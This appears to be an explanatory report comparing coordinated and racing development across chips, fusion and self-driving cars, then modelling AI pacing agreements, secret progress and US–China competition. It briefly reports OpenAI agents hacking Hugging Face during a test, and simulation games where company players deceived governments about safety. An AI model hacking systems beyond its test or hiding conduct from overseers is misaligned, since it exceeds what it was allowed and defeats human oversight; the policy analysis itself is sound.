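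The evidence that the pause caused little delay is stronger than the evidence that it earned the scientists goodwill, because no serious accident ever tested that goodwill. But a small reduction in the risk of a long halt would have been enough to make up for the delay. Even if it had stopped the whole field, a seven-month pause would have caused no net delay on average if it removed a 10% chance of a halt lasting about six years.

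### Computer chips

Different companies make the new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and inspection tools that each generation of chips needs. A chemical company that is ready two years before the printing machines has invested too early, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. To coordinate this work, the American semiconductor industry began publishing a shared roadmap in 1992 of what each kind of equipment would have to do over the next 15 years, and when. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the last edition came out in 2016.

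Agreeing on a common date can save time even if suppliers don't work faster on average. Suppose a new generation of chips needs five suppliers, and each independently finishes at a random time between two and four years from now. Chip makers have to wait for the slowest, which will take about three years and eight months on average. If all five aim for a date three years away and meet it, chip makers can start eight months sooner, although the average supplier takes three years in both cases.

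The roadmap also marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see years in advance where the industry would get stuck, and suppliers which solutions would sell.

Chip makers kept competing while they shared a roadmap. They kept their designs and manufacturing recipes secret, and each tried to reach the next generation first. They often beat the shared schedule. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with 0.18-micrometre features for 2001, but companies were making them in 1999. Chips had improved steadily for decades before the first roadmap, so the industry would have made good progress without one. Rivalry and common targets both encouraged the faster pace of the late 1990s, but how much each contributed is hard to say.

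The industry's biggest joint project, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, was far less punctual. Chip makers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines of the 2000s used a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV uses 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

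Intel and other chip makers set up a company in 1997 to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography with three American national laboratories. Gwyn and Wurm (2008), in *EUV LLC*, report that its three-year programme was extended to six years. ASML's *Making EUV* says that a European programme led by ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, began cooperating with the American one in 1999, while Japan ran its own. But the American government kept Japan's two lithography companies, Nikon and Canon, out of the American programme.

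In the late 1990s the industry expected to use EUV around 2005 or 2006, according to Nanowerk (2014). By 2003 Intel, determined to be first, planned to use it for its 2009 chips. ASML shipped its first two prototypes in 2006, but an early one took 23 hours to print a single wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips. A factory needed at least 100 an hour, about 2,300 times that rate. High-volume production began in 2019, roughly 13 years after the original date and ten years after Intel's.

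The light source caused most of the delay. The machine makes its light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and for years that light was far too dim. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011) attributes the delay to under-investment in light sources. Under-investment is a typical weakness of cooperation. Every chip maker would benefit from a brighter source, so each had a reason to let others pay for it.

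More cooperation helped fix the problem. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, who were rivals, agreed to buy shares in ASML and contribute about €1.4 billion to its research. ASML also bought Cymer, a leading maker of light sources. Production still took another seven years, so much of the difficulty must have been technical.

A race would probably not have produced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography sooner. Nikon built prototypes outside the American and European programmes and then gave up, and no company has overtaken ASML. A single chip maker would also have struggled to pay for a machine that depended on so many specialist suppliers.

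Although EUV arrived more than a decade late, chips kept improving because manufacturers found ways to print fine patterns in several passes with the older light. This added steps and cost. Chipmakers remained rivals despite the shared machine. Samsung and TSMC used EUV in production first, and Intel didn't sell chips made with it until 2023.

### Fusion

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France that should release ten times as much power from fusion as it takes to heat the fuel. American and Soviet leaders proposed a joint project in 1985, and the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed a treaty in 2006. They expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016.

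By 2010 the estimate had risen to around €15 billion, according to Physics World. The starting date moved to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. The 2024 plan moved it to 2034 and added another €5 billion. Gizmodo put the total cost at over $22 billion, four times the initial estimates. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power station would use, are now due in 2039, 54 years after the original proposal.

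According to ITER (2024), its 2025 and 2034 starting dates mark different milestones. Under the earlier plan, operators would have run a brief test of little scientific value in 2025, then spent years finishing the machine. They now expect to start research in 2034 with a more complete machine. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* gives the test's current as 100,000 amperes, compared with 15 million in the new plan. The earlier plan had the machine reaching full current in 2033, and The Chemical Engineer's *ITER postponed by a decade in €5bn overhaul* gives 2036 as the new date for full magnetic energy. By that measure, the 2024 plan added about three years of delay rather than nine, though the project is still far behind its 2006 plan.

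Some of the delay comes from the way the members share the work. They provide most of ITER as finished parts instead of money, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make them. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make some of the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the fuel. Some sections arrived with edges that didn't fit together well enough, and in January 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped ITER from starting to weld them. ITER's managers couldn't simply switch to a better supplier, because the members had divided up the parts by treaty.

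Big decisions also need agreement among governments. The United States left the project in 1999 and rejoined in 2003. France and Japan argued over the site until 2005. In 2014 an independent report found the project in "a malaise" and recommended overhauling its management.

Other fusion projects suggest that cooperation caused only part of ITER's delay. The United States built the National Ignition Facility in California alone, and it opened about six years late at roughly three times its first estimated cost. The Joint European Torus in England was a cooperative project run by a single team with its own money to buy parts, and it started up in 1983, roughly on time and within budget. Partners can therefore build a large fusion machine on time if they put somebody in charge. If ITER would have been six years late anyway, its governance might account for most of the other 12 years, though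 the pandemic and the machine's size explain some of them.

Private companies now hope to overtake ITER. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018, had raised almost $3 billion by 2025 and aimed to start its reactor, SPARC, in 2027. SPARC is much smaller than ITER because its newer superconductor makes stronger magnets. ITER's designers chose an older superconductor before the new one was available in bulk, and a project with seven members can't easily change its design. But the private companies are running late too. Commonwealth originally planned to start SPARC in 2025, and its rival Helion missed a 2024 target for generating electricity.

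The companies have also benefited from public research, including decades of shared experiments that informed ITER's design. Without ITER, governments might have built several smaller machines and learned faster, but they might also have spent the money on something other than fusion. American fusion budgets were already falling in the 1990s.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow the closest comparison of cautious and hurried development, because companies taking each approach worked on the same problem at the same time, often in the same cities. They are much less useful for studying cooperation, since the companies kept their software secret and Waymo sued Uber over stolen designs.

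Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Around 2012 it let employees try a system that drove on motorways while a person supervised. Cameras in the cars showed that people stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep. Google dropped the product, which it could have sold years before a fully driverless car was ready. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

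Uber started its self-driving programme in 2015, and its chief executive considered the technology essential to the company's survival. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had recently cut the staff in each car from two people to one. The person in this car was watching a show on her phone. Uber kept its test cars off public roads for nine months, and in 2020 it handed the programme to another company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company.

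Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, lasted longer. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo had permission to do so. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran into her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

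Cruise didn't clearly tell regulators that one of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian, and three weeks later California suspended its driverless permits. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Cruise, founded in 2013, took nine years to offer paid driverless rides, while Waymo took 11 years to open its service to the public. Cruise hurried and had a working product sooner, but the more cautious Waymo was first to reach lasting use, as in the invented example of the medical AI. Cruise also had the advantage of following a leader that had shown the idea could work.

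Neither accident stopped the field. Waymo launched a limited commercial service nine months after Herzberg's death, and it kept expanding after California suspended Cruise. Most of the delay fell on the company that had the accident, which gives each company a good selfish reason to be careful. The setback formula assumes that an accident halts everybody, so it would overstate how much racing by some companies delayed self-driving cars as a whole.

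### Waymo's growth and safety

Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Growth then slowed. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimated in November that Waymo was providing between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. At the earlier rate, it would have passed a million by the end of October. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that a million weekly rides was Waymo's target for 2026.

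By Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about three instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble recently.

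Outside analysts also find a large benefit. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, as cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Waymo also had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It is too early to say much about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would normally involve only about three.

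A careful company can still have setbacks. In May 2026 Waymo stopped freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and it gradually resumed them from the end of July. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November and that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The November incidents happened despite the fixes Waymo had made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

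Most of the service kept running during these halts. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's weekly rides in California fell from an April peak of about 330,000 to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September. The first freeway pause may therefore have delayed Waymo's growth in the state by several months, although growth had begun to slow before the pause.

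### Was it caution, or money and time?

Waymo had a four-year head start on Cruise and six years on Uber, and it is backed by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

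Waymo's head start can't explain everything, because Cruise had largely caught up in San Francisco before its accident. Cruise was also well funded. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on it, while Waymo's announced funding rounds up to the end of 2024 came to about $11 billion, on top of what Google had spent earlier. Most of the huge recent investment in Waymo came after it had outlasted its rivals, so that investment is partly a result of Waymo's success.

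The effect of patience is hard to separate from the effect of money, though, because a company can spend more than a decade testing only if its owner is willing to lose billions of dollars in the meantime. General Motors might eventually have closed Cruise even without an accident, since it was a car maker funding a service with large losses and no clear date for a profit. The accident probably brought the decision forward, and Cruise's dealings with regulators made the consequences worse.

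Tesla's record fits less well with the idea that caution wins. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Tesla relies on cameras and on driving data from cars it has sold, and it charges customers for software that drives under their supervision. By 2024 federal regulators had linked misuse of Tesla's Autopilot system to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled two million cars to update their software, but it never had to stop selling the system.

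Tesla moved hastily but wasn't the first to offer driverless taxis. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2019 that it would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it didn't offer paid rides until June 2025, and those had an employee in the car. Since then it has expanded quickly. On 17 November 2026 Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, compared with 1,321 for Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Between January and October, Tesla's cars drove about 608,000 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas, their second-busiest city.

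Tesla may still overtake Waymo, because it can build cars cheaply and in large numbers. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or brake pedals. The comparison of Waymo with Uber and Cruise favours caution, but Tesla shows that a company with other income can survive a series of deadly accidents and keep competing.

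### What did the faster cases have in common?

The pause on recombinant DNA research had a planned end. Berg's committee called for the meeting at Asilomar in the same letter that announced the moratorium, so scientists knew when they would decide what came next. Investors could also see that the field would reopen. California's freeway ban has no end date and will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. That gives the company a reason to work quickly, but the ban could last weeks or years.

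Shared standards helped in genetic engineering and chips because they settled questions that every competitor faced. Biologists knew which experiments needed which kind of laboratory, and equipment makers knew what to build and by when. Neither group had to share its best ideas. Rivals in both fields still had plenty to gain from finishing first, and a company that disliked its partners' pace could go ahead on its own within the rules, which ITER's members could not do inside the project.

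Competition may be less essential than these cases suggest. The Joint European Torus finished on time without a commercial race, and EUV was very late despite strong demand from rival chip makers. The problems also differed greatly in difficulty. Making insulin in bacteria was fairly easy once the basic technique existed, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station. Fusion would probably still have taken longer if the two fields had swapped institutions.

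The contrast between common rules and common ownership is more useful for AI. Developers could agree on safety tests, and on a short pause whenever a system fails them, while still competing on everything else. That would resemble the arrangements for recombinant DNA. A single international AI project in which governments divide the chips, data centres and research by treaty would be much more like ITER, and would need strong central management to avoid the same delays.

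## Would rival developers keep to a shared pace?

An agreement on safety tests or speed helps only while developers keep to it. If three companies slow down and a fourth does not, the fourth may win, and all of them know this before they sign. Researchers have modelled when rivals would hold back anyway, and in 2026 some AI companies began to try holding back.

### Cutting corners to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the temptation to cut corners on safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. A winner with a precaution level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

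Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and a team gains only if it wins without a disaster. If every team makes the best choice it can, given what the others do, the chance of disaster depends on how many teams there are and what they know:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 60% |
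| Everyone's skill | 42% | 61% |

More teams increase the risk because each is less likely to win on skill alone, and the best two are usually closer in skill. Knowing more about the teams' skill also increases the risk, which surprised the three researchers. When two teams know nothing about either's skill, neither gains by taking fewer precautions. A team that dropped a tenth of its precautions would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins would end in disaster. Once everyone's skill is public, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can take only 0.3 of the precautions without losing to a rival who takes none.

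As Fudenberg and Koh point out, teams in this model make one decision and never revisit it. No team can slow down on condition that the others do, so the model leaves out the main way real rivals might cooperate.

### What makes cooperation hold?

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

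*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to describe the case for racing, which it goes on to reject. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore scores higher by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 2 instead of nothing if the other does.

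The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them can change the best choice. Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5 points instead of 4, perhaps because rivals can copy the winner quickly. A company then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. If both companies racing is also worth only 0.5 points to each, because the race would probably end badly, that threshold falls to 50%.

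Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could improve the odds by correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight, and rewarding each other for meeting safety standards. They also cite research suggesting that a leader who is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Likewise, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader at least one point ahead can take every precaution and still win.

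### When would two firms pace themselves?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). They can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

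A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a rate β for each unit its rival adds, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety threshold equally valuable. There are three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
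- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every stage isn't.

For example, suppose g is 0.5, α is 30% and β is 20%. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both advance at the speed of safety research, profits grow by 5%. By pacing together, they give up five percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile only if it removes a yearly risk of more than 5%. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 15 points, so it slows down only if the risk is above 15%.

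Now suppose the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety. The table gives the value of each course in years of current profits:

| Yearly disaster rate when AI is ahead of safety | Both race | Both pace | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing |

At 10%, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is still enough to deter a profit-maximising firm.

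Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth. If g rises to 0.8 in the example, the two thresholds fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, so a 10% risk is enough to rule out permanent racing.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to let its rival catch up. It waits for safety research if necessary, then advances no faster than safety does, while the follower races until they are level. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because during a pause existing systems stay dangerous and profits stop growing. In the example, with a 10% risk and two equal firms, a pause is worthwhile only if safety research can catch up within about 3.2 years.

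In this model, pacing always slows progress. A capability that takes ten years to reach at full speed takes 20 at half speed. Firms benefit from pacing because they survive to enjoy their profits. If they raced for ten years with a 10% yearly risk, they would have only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. The model assumes that AI doesn't help with research, development costs nothing, and every disaster is permanent, so it leaves out all three arguments for cooperation being faster.

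### Hidden progress

Cheating is more attractive if rivals notice it late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a system and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed systems. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rivals respond.

In the example, if the yearly risk is 5.5%, the agreement holds even when a firm can hide its progress for about six months. At 6% it holds for about a year of hidden progress, and at 10% for almost six years. Above 15%, it holds no matter how long a firm can hide its progress. Secrecy therefore matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

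The model probably understates the problem, because hidden systems in the model cause no danger until a firm deploys them. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

Transparency helps here, but knowledge of rivals made things worse in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Firms in that model decide only once, so they can use the information only to work out how few precautions to take, whereas firms that keep responding to each other can also use it to catch cheating. Developers who want an agreement to last therefore need to know whether their rivals are complying, but might be safer not knowing exactly how close the contest is.

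### What did developers propose and do in 2026?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
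2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk also voiced support, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

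Employees of AI companies also backed pacing in an open letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

A way to measure pace could help rival developers keep to a shared one. Kahn's article on OpenAI's chief scientist describes the scientist's interest in perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Developers could agree to limit how much the best score falls each year. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text, so a company could respect the limit and still race.

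The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much more ambitious plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Fudenberg and Koh cite its work on how the United States and China could hold each other to an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) added more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing more generally. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress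 on safety by January.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before listing its shares. The author accepts that some delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

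Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who could eventually verify this kind of claim. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The company's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day. If investors don't punish a company for slowing down, it has less to lose if its rivals don't slow down too.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This doesn't prove that Google would reject a shared limit. Nobody had imposed or agreed to one when Anthropic made the first move with its delay, and Anthropic was also releasing products.

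### How much would a speed limit slow research?

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These waits directly delay research feedback, which is the main reason for thinking that smoother progress could be faster.

The delay is small if AI's help grows gradually, because researchers' tools keep improving even though they are always slightly older. In the earlier example based on METR's central estimate, AGI takes 11.9 years. If researchers could use only models at least 90 days old, it would take about 12.2 years, or 12 weeks longer. A 14-day wait would add about two weeks.

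The same rule would cause a much longer delay in an intelligence explosion. In Christiano's example of ever-shorter doublings in research speed, ten doublings would fit within a year. If each new model had to wait three months before helping with the next, and nothing useful happened in the meantime, those ten doublings would take 39 months. In practice, older models would keep working during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. A waiting period therefore slows progress only a little if AI improves slowly and a lot if it improves very quickly, which is presumably what its supporters want.

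### Does anyone claim that pacing brings AI sooner?

None of these proposals is presented as a way to bring advanced AI sooner. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, at least eight times as long as Anthropic's delay. The AI Futures Project aims for a later date. The open letter's signatories ask for the means to pace development, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

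Amodei says that progress would still seem fast, and that American companies could keep their commercial advantage under a coordinated approach. Neither claim is about when AGI would arrive. Supporters of pacing accept a delay because they think the extra time would make AI safer. Their case doesn't depend on cooperation being faster, and it gives little support to the idea that it is.

### Who would gain from a limit, and who would lose?

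Some critics think limits would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large laboratories would write the rules because they can afford many lawyers. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who enforce the rules.

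Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on the rule. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which a large company can afford more easily. If compliance costs $50 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1% of a $50 billion budget and half of a $100 million one. A limit on the most capable systems instead holds back the leader and gives followers time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. A law could exempt smaller developers from the fixed costs until they approach the frontier.

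Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying near the front, Anthropic spreads good safety practices but also encourages rivals to hurry towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify speeding up rivals.

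Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If advanced AI would save ten million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean ten million more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, that delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about one in 800.

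That standard is easy to meet if developers use the time well, but if a delay doesn't improve safety, lives are lost for no benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the worry that safety research depends on having advanced systems to study, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak systems of the time. He now considers current models a rich source of insight for safety research, and expects a year or two with them to be very useful.

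### Would China overtake?

The most common objection to a shared pace is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will keep going and take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examines how much Chinese progress depends on American work. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, judging by release dates. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models.

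American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain slightly more than that, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, hear about methods that work, and sometimes steal secrets.

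Giving up some computing power would therefore slow American companies less than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so if 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, halving American computing power would set them back about three and a quarter months.

Slowing down for longer is riskier. Suppose American developers advance at half speed for a year while Chinese developers keep making the progress they could make alone. The underlying lead falls from 13 months to seven. If Chinese developers still close half of that lead by following American work, the actual gap shrinks from six and a half months to three and a half. After a second year at half speed, the underlying lead is one month. The United States could probably slow down somewhat on its own and stay ahead, but the delay of one or two years that Amodei wants could erase the entire lead unless China also slowed down or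 lost access to chips.

If American companies instead kept finished models private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. But the delay would slow only public access, since American companies would keep improving their models internally.

American companies are also trying to prevent copying directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding ability is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

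Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold American advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years, and concludes that safety rules would cause too little delay to decide the outcome. This is a good argument for testing and monitoring, which slow development only slightly, but a weaker one for pacing, which is meant to slow it.

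Amodei wants to protect the lead over China by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions make an American slowdown safer but could make a joint one harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins.

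### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI isn't in any country's interest, even if AGI could give the winner control over everyone else. A race makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control over AI, misuse by a small group, and a war started to stop a rival from winning. They think these risks depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others. For example, if a race raised each of five independent risks from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from about 10% to 23%.

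Many of these disasters would harm the winner too, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing alone from 4 points to below 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back as well. Each country's choice then depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects what its rival does.

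They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. If the prize is smaller than people think, there is less reason to take risks for it. This argument applies more to governments than to companies, which still have a reason to compete even if they expect only a temporary commercial lead.

Whether rivals would keep to a shared pace depends heavily on China's intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind on models while using AI in factories and robots. If that is right, an all-out American effort to win could provoke China into racing. But even if China is content to follow, it might take the lead if the United States slowed down enough.

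Role-playing games give a less hopeful picture of such agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, and deception was common even when players agreed to slow down. Company players often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

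These are the facilitators' impressions of a game whose rules assume something like a race, so they are weak evidence about real governments. But the players had much less at stake than real companies and still found it hard to trust each other. They often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so nobody gained the advantage they had been racing for.
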